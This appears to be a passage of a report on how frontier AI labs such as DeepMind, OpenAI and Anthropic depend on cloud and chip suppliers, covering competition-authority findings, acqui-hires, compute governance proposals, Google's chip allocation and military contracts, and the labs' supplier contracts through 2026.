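Microsoft's investment in Mistral, a French developer, was the easiest case for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Microsoft's stake would be less than 1 per cent with no board seat, and Mistral could sell its models on other platforms, according to MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*. The CMA used the case to set out a test it later applied again, which is whether a contract for computing power makes a developer dependent enough to give the supplier material influence.

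Google's stake in Anthropic was much larger, but it came with no votes or board seat. The CMA found in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google could consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but that other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supply to avoid depending on one company. It also bought compute from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and kept raising money from other investors. Google and Anthropic were in frequent contact, mostly about technical matters, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google in setting its commercial policy.

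MLex describes an older case that turned out differently. In 2019 Amazon bought 16 per cent of the food delivery company Deliveroo, and the CMA thought this gave Amazon enough influence to justify an investigation, particularly because Amazon also had a board seat and supplied Deliveroo's cloud computing. Google's 14 per cent stake in Anthropic is almost as large, but Google has no board seat and Anthropic has a second cloud supplier. Those differences seem to have mattered more than the size of the stake.

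The CMA said that Amazon's consultation rights and cloud contract could in principle contribute to material influence over Anthropic, but it went no further because Anthropic's UK business was too small. Its decision was therefore not a finding that Anthropic was independent of Amazon, its largest supplier. Amazon had also obtained the right to be told first if control of Anthropic was about to change, according to UKTN (2024).

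Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came closest to giving the investor control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree" of material influence over OpenAI, and Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence since 2019. By 2025 it was too late for the CMA to review how Microsoft had gained that influence, so it could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained control. It decided that Microsoft had not, partly because OpenAI had found new investors and had just won more freedom to buy compute elsewhere. The CMA saw Microsoft's role in OpenAI's November 2023 crisis as that of an influential participant rather than the driving force.

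### The levers a supplier holds

The two investigations help distinguish what suppliers have done from what they could do. Nearly all the evidence of pressure on a lab concerns Microsoft and OpenAI. This may be because their partnership was older and more exclusive, or because the CMA investigated it more thoroughly.

Ownership gives an investor power through votes, vetoes and the promise of more money. Amazon and Google had no votes at Anthropic, and there is no public evidence that either used its consultation rights to change a decision. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board either, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) saw instances of Microsoft using its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI also complained that Microsoft was using a right over OpenAI's planned restructuring to gain influence elsewhere.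 The CMA thought Microsoft's possible use of that right was consistent with a high degree of influence.

Contract terms can restrict a lab's choices without anyone giving an order. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its product with OpenAI's publicly available service instead. The published decision omits Microsoft's reply, so the case suggests but does not prove that Microsoft vetoed the collaboration. Microsoft did not stop every deal with a competitor, and it seems to have been content for OpenAI to put ChatGPT into Apple's devices.

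A supplier can also pressure a lab through its allocation of scarce chips. The CMA found that control over OpenAI's compute let Microsoft put "significant pressure" on it. An action by Microsoft, which the published text does not identify, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds. OpenAI supplied part of this evidence in September and October 2024, while it was renegotiating with Microsoft and stood to gain from a regulator's sympathy. It had earlier told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. The CMA also relied on Microsoft's own documents, which makes the finding more credible.

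Cloud companies could also restrict compute for labs they have not invested in. The FTC's staff raised the possibility that an investor would do this to its partner's rivals, but reported no case of it. They did find that smaller developers could not get enough compute. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods. Another document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding chips. In a shortage, big long-term contracts can leave too little compute for other labs, even if nobody intends this.

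Specialised chips make it harder for a lab to leave its cloud provider. Amazon and Google do not sell their AI chips to other cloud companies, and code written for one kind of chip often needs rewriting for another. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. A lab that trains on Amazon's Trainium chips therefore risks a similar delay if it falls out with Amazon. Anthropic reduced this risk by also using Google's chips, but had to maintain software for both.

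A cloud company can use its information about a lab and its control over distribution without asking the lab for anything, unlike its other sources of influence. FTC staff found that at least one investor regularly received sensitive business information. They also found that a cloud company tracked how often customers chose its own models over other developers' and used the figures in business decisions. It is less clear whether any investor copied its partner's research, though one company's documents mentioned the risk of partners "cloning" it. A cloud company could also promote its own models over a lab's in its online catalogue, but neither authority reported this happening.

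The published findings of the FTC and the CMA don't describe any cloud company telling a lab to skip a safety test or release a model early. Both agencies were looking for harm to competition, so they might not have reported such an instruction. But the commercial pressure they found could affect safety indirectly, by making it more costly to delay a model's release.

### The partners' reply

The companies answered that their deals had created competition. Amazon said it was helping "to spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. After the Mistral decision, Microsoft argued that investment and partnership were essential to new companies in the field, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's partnership with AI startup Mistral avoids probe by UK's CMA*.

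There is a good case that investment from Google and Amazon helped Anthropic compete with them. Claude competes directly with Google's Gemini and Amazon's own models, and Anthropic would have struggled to pay for frontier training from its early revenue. One of the companies the FTC studied thought that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships were an important way for them to get enough compute. But Anthropic also had investors that were not cloud companies, and nobody can know how far it would have got with their money and an ordinary cloud contract.

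Anthropic said it remained "an independent company", in a statement carried by the East Anglian Daily Times. Its legal structure supports this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects some of its directors. Amazon and Google could not outvote those directors, because their shares carried no votes.

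OpenAI and Microsoft made a similar argument about control. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to build and how to divide resources between research, safety work and products. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for companies, in August 2023 and aimed it at Microsoft's existing customers. The CMA accepted that OpenAI chose its own research and had sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests. Most of its evidence of Microsoft's influence concerned how OpenAI sold its models and whom it worked with. On this evidence, the labs kept most of their freedom over research but gave up some over customers and sales.

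### Labs that stopped building frontier models alone

Three start-ups gave up much of their independence in 2024. A cloud company hired each start-up's leaders and many of its researchers and paid to license its technology, but did not buy the start-up.

Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, had started Inflection with others to build a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the entire team, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, and Suleyman became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the deal at $650 million. In June Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept, which was building software agents to carry out tasks on a computer, and put him in charge of one of its AI units. In August Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The deal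 brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left Google after finding it too cautious about AI, and Google made him one of three leaders of its work on Gemini.

The cost of compute partly explains these deals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the figure would approach $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, which would have cost about $750 million at the chip's launch price. Inflection could perhaps have paid for one more generation of models. When Adept announced its deal, it said its original plan would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money for its models. Character.AI said it would rely more on other developers' models because many more good ones had become available.

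The buyers already had compute, so they had a different motive. The FTC's staff linked these deals to the shortage of people who knew how to train large models. Google's payment for Character.AI makes little sense unless Google wanted to hire Shazeer. In the Inflection case, the CMA similarly concluded that hiring a team with the right knowledge could count as a merger "even without further assets", as quoted in Computer Weekly. The CMA cleared the deal because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition.

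Anthropic faced the same rising costs as the three start-ups but stayed independent, so the price of compute does not fully explain why they did not. Anthropic had persuaded two cloud companies to fund it while it continued to sell its own models. The three start-ups had less to offer an investor that wanted a frontier model for its cloud customers, and their founders could get the computers they wanted by taking a job. As at DeepMind ten years earlier, the people who cared most about building advanced AI had a strong reason to join a company that had the computers.

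### Using cloud companies to enforce rules on labs

Governments could also use this dependence to regulate labs. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed legally requiring compute providers to act as intermediaries between regulators and labs, much as banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Providers would protect their data centres against model theft, keep records of who used large amounts of compute, check that customers were doing what they had declared, and cut off those who broke the rules.

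A provider could do the basic checks without reading a lab's data or inspecting its model, because it already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Patterns of use can also help it tell training from inference. Suppose a regulator wanted to know about every training run above 10^26 operations. On the chip in this report's earlier example, a run that size would take about 70 million chip-hours, which would be hard to hide from the provider. The provider could not tell from this whether the model was dangerous, so a regulator would still need to test it.

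In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. Heim, Fist and colleagues wanted to add checks and enforcement.

The proposal would make a lab's commercial supplier something like its inspector. Google could end up checking Anthropic's training runs while competing with Anthropic and owning part of it. A law could limit this conflict by requiring providers to send the information only to the regulator and to get the regulator's approval before cutting off a customer. It would also need to cover companies that own their data centres, such as Google and xAI. Otherwise, labs that rent computing power would face closer supervision than rivals that don't.

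A careful lab might still welcome a rule that cloud companies enforced against all large developers. If a lab delays a model for safety reasons today, it has to keep paying for its machines while its competitors carry on. Under such a rule, the delay would put it at less of a disadvantage, because competitors would have to meet the same requirements before they could go ahead.

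## DeepMind inside Google, 2023–2026

Two years after refusing DeepMind independence, Google made the lab central to its business. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other large AI lab, and put Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. Hassabis got more researchers and a stronger claim on Google's computing power. He also became responsible for the models that Google's products would run on, so the company had more reason to direct his work.

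### Why Google merged its labs

Google Brain had developed within the company's research division. Its researchers helped invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and mostly chose their own projects. They shared chips through an unusual internal market, which two of them described in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, and prices rose and fell with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits for bigger experiments, and some used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

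This worked while models were small. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and turned to large language models. Two labs building separate models would have needed two very large clusters of chips.

Hassabis told Fortune in February 2026 that a shortage of computing power was a main reason for the merger. Google wanted all its talent on one project, he said, and even Google "didn't have enough compute to have two frontier projects under one house". When Google announced the merger nearly three years earlier, Pichai told staff that a single team backed by the company's computing resources would make faster progress, and he did not mention a shortage. The two explanations are compatible, because a company in a hurry to catch up has good reason to concentrate its chips on one model.

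Google owns more AI compute than any other company, so Hassabis cannot have meant that it had too few machines overall. It also used them for search, advertising and cloud customers, and chose not to divert enough from those businesses to run a second frontier project. Compute made two labs expensive to run, and Google, which owned both, decided that the second was not worth the money.

Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and reported to Pichai. Two people familiar with the matter told Fortune (2023) that he would leave management. His first task was to help lead work on the series of models that became Gemini, which could handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

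### From research to products

Hassabis described the merged lab to Fortune as Google's "engine room". He said it took a year to 18 months to rebuild the company's systems so that a new model could quickly reach Search, YouTube and Chrome. He was proud of creating a "shipping culture", a habit of releasing products fast. A few years earlier, he had been trying to protect DeepMind's research from Google's commercial needs.

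Google also moved product teams into the lab. In October 2024 Pichai transferred the group behind the Gemini chatbot from the search and advertising unit to DeepMind. In *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw*, Peers saw this as a late fix to an arrangement that had held Google back against OpenAI. In June 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, the additional job of Google's chief AI architect. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California and reported to Pichai in the new job while still reporting to Hassabis in the old one, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

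By December 2026 the lab's work ranged well beyond research. 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026) described a DeepMind employee's posted list of releases from a few weeks. Besides new Gemini models, the list included a hosting service for software agents, a command-line tool for programmers, rewritten developer documentation, voice cloning and a video editor. It also included Genie 4, which generates virtual worlds that users can explore in real time and is closer to the lab's older interests.

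Hassabis defended the change as necessary for doing science. AlphaFold cost a great deal to create, he told Fortune, and Google can give away work like this only if it also succeeds commercially. He expected commerce to help with safety too, since banks and health companies will want guarantees about how their AI systems behave. That is plausible for faults that customers would notice, but commercial pressure gives Google less reason to hold back a model that is useful to its customers and dangerous to other people.

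Researchers noticed the change when they tried to get chips. Google changed what they worked on through how it allocated chips, without having to forbid any line of research. Andrew Dai, who worked on AI at Google until he left to found a start-up, told the Los Angeles Times that people who wanted more computing power often picked short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that researchers who joined the big training run got computing power and promotions, while those who stayed out might get no accelerators at all.

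### How Google divides its chips

Three main groups use Google's TPUs: researchers, the teams that run products such as Search, and cloud customers. Google plans how to divide the chips years ahead, but priorities can shift with little notice, a source told CNBC (cited in The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*). Hoodline (2026), drawing on The Information, reported that Google was setting up executive councils to balance cloud deals, products and long-term research. As chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu also helps settle disputes over TPUs.

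Pichai explained the order of priority on an earnings call in July 2026, according to AllMind's transcript. Google starts with what it needs to develop AGI at the frontier, then provides for its main products, including Search and YouTube, and its cloud business. Within the cloud business, it favours customers who use Google's own models over those who only want to rent chips. Google increasingly serves customers who only want chips by installing TPUs in their data centres or those of other companies.

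Some researchers, though, have struggled to get enough computing power for their work. In the summer of 2025 Dai photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. He wanted to build AI that understood images better, but concluded that he would never get enough computing power for it at Google. He also recalled that in 2024 the company paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run, and that some people then gave up on their work.

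Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. He left in 2024 to co-found ReflectionAI. When Anna Goldie planned to leave for a start-up, Google offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway, and after raising $335 million her company had about as much compute as Google had offered her. She told the Los Angeles Times that she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

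In August 2026, CNBC reported that many DeepMind researchers were frustrated by the shortage of TPUs while Google Cloud was selling them to its rival Anthropic. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* linked this to a series of departures from the lab. The same week, Google Cloud announced that Mirendil, a new AI lab, would use more than $100 million worth of TPUs and Nvidia chips.

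The evidence that people left because of chips is mixed. Several of the researchers who complained had founded companies, and a story about Google's bureaucracy helps a founder recruit. The DeepMind engineers who spoke to Fortune (2026) gave other reasons for the departures: rivals were poaching staff, Google had fallen behind on coding, and people wanted shares in labs that were about to go public.

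The lab as a whole also had plenty of computing power. Epoch AI's middle estimate for December 2025 gave DeepMind about a third more than Anthropic, although the uncertainty was large. Pichai may well have been right that frontier models came first. If so, Gemini could have taken most of the lab's chips, and the shortage would have fallen mainly on researchers whose ideas did not fit Google's plan for Gemini. A small experiment does not always show whether an idea is good. Hassabis said that researchers "need a lot of chips" to try ideas at a big enough scale, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*.

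### Why Google sells chips that its researchers want

Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $30.7 billion, up 103 per cent from a year earlier, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. In the same quarter, Google's parent Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than it took in, mostly because of data centres and chips. It borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Research projects add to this spending and may never earn anything, whereas cloud contracts help to pay for it.

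Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that selling complete TPU systems brings in about $35 billion per gigawatt, with an operating margin a little above 30 per cent. On those figures, keeping one gigawatt of systems for research would cost Google roughly $11 billion in lost profit, besides the cost of the machines. By comparison, the DeepMind loan that Google waived in 2019 was £1.1 billion. In 2026 Google could still afford to fund DeepMind's research without quick returns, but doing so had become much more expensive.

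Kan and colleagues also estimated that Anthropic was buying more than a fifth of all the TPUs due to ship between July 2026 and the end of 2027, on top of those it rented. They compared Gemini's annual revenue of $12 billion with a forecast of nearly $200 billion a year from outside AI customers by the end of 2027, and concluded that Google had given up on the frontier for the sake of its cloud business. The comparison is lopsided because it uses a past quarter for Gemini but a forecast for outside customers, and it seems to leave out what Gemini does for Google's search and advertising.

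As a shareholder, Google also gains from Anthropic's growth. If Claude beats Gemini, Google loses some customers, but it still collects Anthropic's payments for chips and its stake rises in value. An independent lab that depends on its own model has nothing similar to offset the lost customers. Winning with Gemini was less urgent for Google than for DeepMind's researchers.

Anthropic's claim on the chips is also legally stronger than DeepMind's. Google has multi-year contracts to supply Anthropic with several gigawatts of TPU capacity, and would lose revenue and probably face a lawsuit if it broke them. DeepMind's allocation is part of an internal plan, which Google's managers can change. Dai made the same point about his start-up, saying that if it paid for a certain amount of compute over the next year, it would get that compute and "no one's going to take it away from you".

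Google is the largest owner of AI compute, but on the July call its executives said they would rent more data centre capacity from other companies until Google had built enough of its own. It was renting partly to serve AI labs that compete with Google's own. Pichai admitted that renting could be costly for a few months, but he thought it worthwhile to support very large cloud customers who would stay for years.

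Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that competition for chips and budgets is inevitable but is "not a zero-sum game", in an interview which Acento reprinted as *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*. Over several years he has a good case, because outside sales help pay for new chip designs and data centres that DeepMind also uses. In any one quarter, though, the supply of chips is nearly fixed, and a TPU that Anthropic is using cannot run a DeepMind experiment.

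The 2014 sale gave DeepMind access to Google's computers, but no right to any particular share of them. The size of that share matters a great deal to DeepMind's researchers because the lab needs compute. Google owns both the lab and the chips, so it can change the share without DeepMind's consent.

### From a ban on weapons to a Pentagon contract

When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they secured a contractual ban on military use. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google responded with a set of AI Principles that included a broader pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

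Google removed that pledge in February 2025. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the decision angered many DeepMind engineers, who felt the company was going back on its word. Google had written the principles itself and promised them to the public at large, so it could rewrite them without anyone's agreement. The independent board that DeepMind's founders had sought until 2021 might at least have had to discuss the change.

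Because the 2014 agreement was a contract with DeepMind, it should have been harder to set aside. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the military clause expired, somebody waived it, or Google reads it more narrowly. Hassabis was one of the few people in a position to object, but in 2025 he defended Google's military sales.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. These worries are harder to settle on a classified network, because most of the people who built the model cannot see how the customer uses it.

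Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and said he was ashamed to be associated with the lab over the decision. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety there for more than two years, resigned in June. He wrote that he had spent months arguing against the deal inside the company and had tried to persuade Dean, without success.

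Other employees said publicly that they had resigned over the contract. According to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), people inside Google said the contract often came up in exit interviews, though some blamed low morale on burnout and on being behind competitors. Nolan found that many employees had paid the deal little attention, while for others it was decisive.

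In May a group of DeepMind staff in London began a campaign for union recognition, the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. Nolan traces it to the removal of the weapons pledge 15 months earlier, and says the Pentagon contract finally triggered it. The organisers were also unhappy about Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021.

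Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. By August the two sides disagreed about which employees the union would represent. Google said the process was at an early stage and that it would negotiate in good faith.

DeepMind's researchers had some bargaining power because rivals wanted to hire them, but leaving would not necessarily have taken them away from military work. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals for classified use. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk.

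The labs' need for compute does little to explain which of them accepted the Pentagon's terms. Independence let a lab's leaders make their own decisions about military customers, but it didn't determine what they decided. Anthropic refused the terms even though it rented much of its computing power from Google and Amazon, which had both accepted them. OpenAI agreed, though it had no parent company that could overrule it.

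Google had that right at DeepMind because it owned the lab. Employees who objected could petition, organise or resign, but they had no contract or board they could use to stop the deal. An independent DeepMind would have made its own choice, though given what Hassabis said in 2025, it might have made the same one.

### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's job

On 5 August 2026 Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was handing over the daily running of DeepMind. He became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and stayed in charge of Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai and responsible for Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab.

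Dean announced his departure the same day, after 27 years at Google, to start a company in which Google would invest. Three other senior researchers joined him, including Oriol Vinyals, who had been one of Gemini's leaders. In June, Noam Shazeer, another Gemini leader, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic.

Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to think about the big picture and to help make sure AGI goes well for humanity. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody had pushed him out. They said he had been passing duties to Kavukcuoglu for about a year and got little satisfaction from being a technology executive rather than a scientist. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while, which fits a voluntary handover but could also mean that Google was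 easing him out.

The timing of the leadership change looked bad for Google. Gemini 3 had led the field in late 2025, but its planned successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed deadlines in June and July. Engineers blamed the company for neglecting coding while it defended its search business against ChatGPT. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that Google did not attribute the change to the delays. The article also quoted Dan Shipper, a software executive, who thought Hassabis cared more about other research, such as world models, than about the coding race. Kavukcuoglu later acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities no longer centred on frontier language models.

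Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and that Google was partly absorbing the lab. One called it a "small step" in a longer trend. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, with Hassabis and much of the leadership staying in London.

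Google's denial is hard to test from outside. Kavukcuoglu came from within DeepMind, which he joined in 2012, before Google bought it, and he has led some of its best-known research. But he kept his job as Google's chief AI architect. Since June 2025 he had reported to Hassabis on the lab's technology and to Pichai on getting it into products. After August he reported to Pichai on both, so a conflict between research and products no longer had to go through a separate chief executive who could take the lab's side.

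The change mattered because much of DeepMind's autonomy had depended on Google's wish to keep Hassabis. The lab's legal position stayed the same, since Google already owned it. As chair, Hassabis can still advise and persuade, but he no longer controls daily operations. An adviser's threat to leave worries a company less than the same threat from a chief executive who might take the lab's best people with him.

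### The return with Gemini 4

Two days after the announcement, Kan and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis that DeepMind's chances of reaching the frontier again had "dropped to zero". Their prediction proved wrong within three months. Google released Gemini 4 Argon and then, on 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon (ABC Color, *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses*, 2026). Two more versions, Hydrogen and Neon, followed by the end of November. Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reported that the releases put Google back among the leaders on industry benchmarks. Gemini researchers had kept the article by Kan and colleagues on their desks as motivation and demanded a retraction.

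The August reorganisation does not deserve most of the credit. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that the lab had identified the necessary investments six or seven months earlier, in the spring, when Hassabis was still chief executive. By July Google was already training Gemini 4, and Pichai said it was putting a lot of its compute into the effort. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI systems that help develop their successors.

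Gemini 4 supports Pichai's claim about who gets chips first. Google trained a frontier model while selling TPUs to Anthropic on a huge scale, so the sales left DeepMind enough compute for its main task. The sales may have slowed the work, and Google might have recovered sooner with more chips, but neglect of coding explains the poor start to the year better than a lack of hardware does.

Kavukcuoglu said in November that leading the frontier was Google's highest priority, and described AGI as the lab's "north star". As long as both aims require the same model, DeepMind can have almost all the compute it wants and feel quite free. Researchers with other ideas can be less confident of getting compute. Dai's work on images fit those aims less well, and he had to leave Google to get the chips for it.

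## OpenAI and Anthropic spread their dependence over several suppliers, 2025–2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both added suppliers in 2025 and 2026, which DeepMind could not do because Google owned both the lab and the chips. At the start of 2025, Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google. By December 2026, OpenAI had large contracts with five companies and Anthropic with eight.

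### How OpenAI loosened its tie to Microsoft

Microsoft gradually gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing power. On 21 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI could get new capacity from other suppliers. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new contract first. It also said it had "approved" OpenAI's plans to build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training. OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure, and Microsoft remained the only cloud company that could host OpenAI's API, the service that lets developers build its models into their own software.

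OpenAI used its new freedom the same day. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, took responsibility for finance, and OpenAI for operations. The other initial shareholders were Oracle, a software and cloud computing company, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm.

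The $500 billion was an aim, and the partners did not yet have most of the money. By September 2025, they had planned nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years (SoftBank, 2025). The largest part was a contract with Oracle for up to 4.5 gigawatts, worth more than $300 billion. In November 2026, Oracle said its first campus, in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete and that it had raised all the money it needed for the contract, according to UA.News' *Oracle says contract with OpenAI is fully funded*. OpenAI had already trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene, so by then it could build a frontier model at a site Microsoft did not run.

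In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft had held a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure since 2019, which gave it bargaining power. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would support the change and hold about 27 per cent of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. It also gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy computing power from other suppliers without offering Microsoft the business first. OpenAI secured this partly by agreeing to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, nearly 20 times the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested or promised by early 2023.

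Besides computing purchases, the October agreement covered OpenAI's releases and customers. It allowed OpenAI to publish the weights of some models, which lets anyone download and run them, and to sell API access to American national security agencies through any cloud. OpenAI had needed a supplier's agreement to do either, so it did not fully control its releases and customers.

### The end of the AGI clause

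Under the original contract, OpenAI's nonprofit board could end Microsoft's rights to new technology by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. The October 2025 agreement took away most of that power. An independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, and even then Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Verification would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive hosting of the API, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030.

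The rest of the clause was mostly about money. OpenAI would have saved a great deal by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would have had strong reason to object, which explains why they wanted a panel. But a dispute over revenue has little to do with keeping a dangerous system from being used commercially.

The two companies dropped the clause altogether in April 2026. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft feared this would break their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft had considered legal action over OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon. Under the new terms, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they will normally appear on Azure first (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence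 still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how far its technology advances. The Irish Times reports that the share is 20 per cent and also applies to sales on rival clouds. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

OpenAI gained control over where it buys and sells. In exchange, its nonprofit board lost the only contract clause that let it withhold a very powerful system from OpenAI's largest outside shareholder. The clause was of doubtful use while Azure was OpenAI's only cloud. By April 2026 OpenAI could run its models elsewhere, so the clause was becoming easier to use when the board gave it up.

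### OpenAI's new suppliers

By early December 2026 OpenAI had promised its suppliers more than $730 billion. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, gives about $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for Amazon, $22 billion for the cloud company CoreWeave and $20 billion for the chip designer Cerebras. Many of these sums are upper limits, and three-quarters of the money would go to Oracle and Microsoft.

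OpenAI has published no prospectus, so outsiders know little about how firmly these contracts bind it. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which tracks compute contracts, found no public cancellation terms for most of them. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of around $600 billion in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

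OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in early December, almost 20 per cent below the company's internal target, and growth had stalled. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported this, Oracle's shares fell 9.4 per cent in a day, CoreWeave's 12.2 per cent and Cerebras's 17.7 per cent. OpenAI's contract could account for about 45 per cent of Oracle's order book, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the data centres.

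OpenAI has some protection because so much of Oracle's future depends on it. Oracle cannot easily punish OpenAI and would probably renegotiate before cutting it off. But OpenAI now also relies on Oracle's ability to borrow. If lenders lose confidence in Oracle, OpenAI could lose data centres it is counting on, even if it has made every payment.

### What Anthropic spends, and who sells Claude

Much more is known about Anthropic because it published a prospectus on 26 October 2026. American companies must file this document with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, and they can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

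Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least two-thirds of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion, so running the finished models is very profitable.

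Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that bill overall, but not in every quarter. Compute and infrastructure cost the company 251 per cent of its revenue in early 2025 and 48 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The figure rose to 58 per cent in the third quarter, when Anthropic made a small operating loss.

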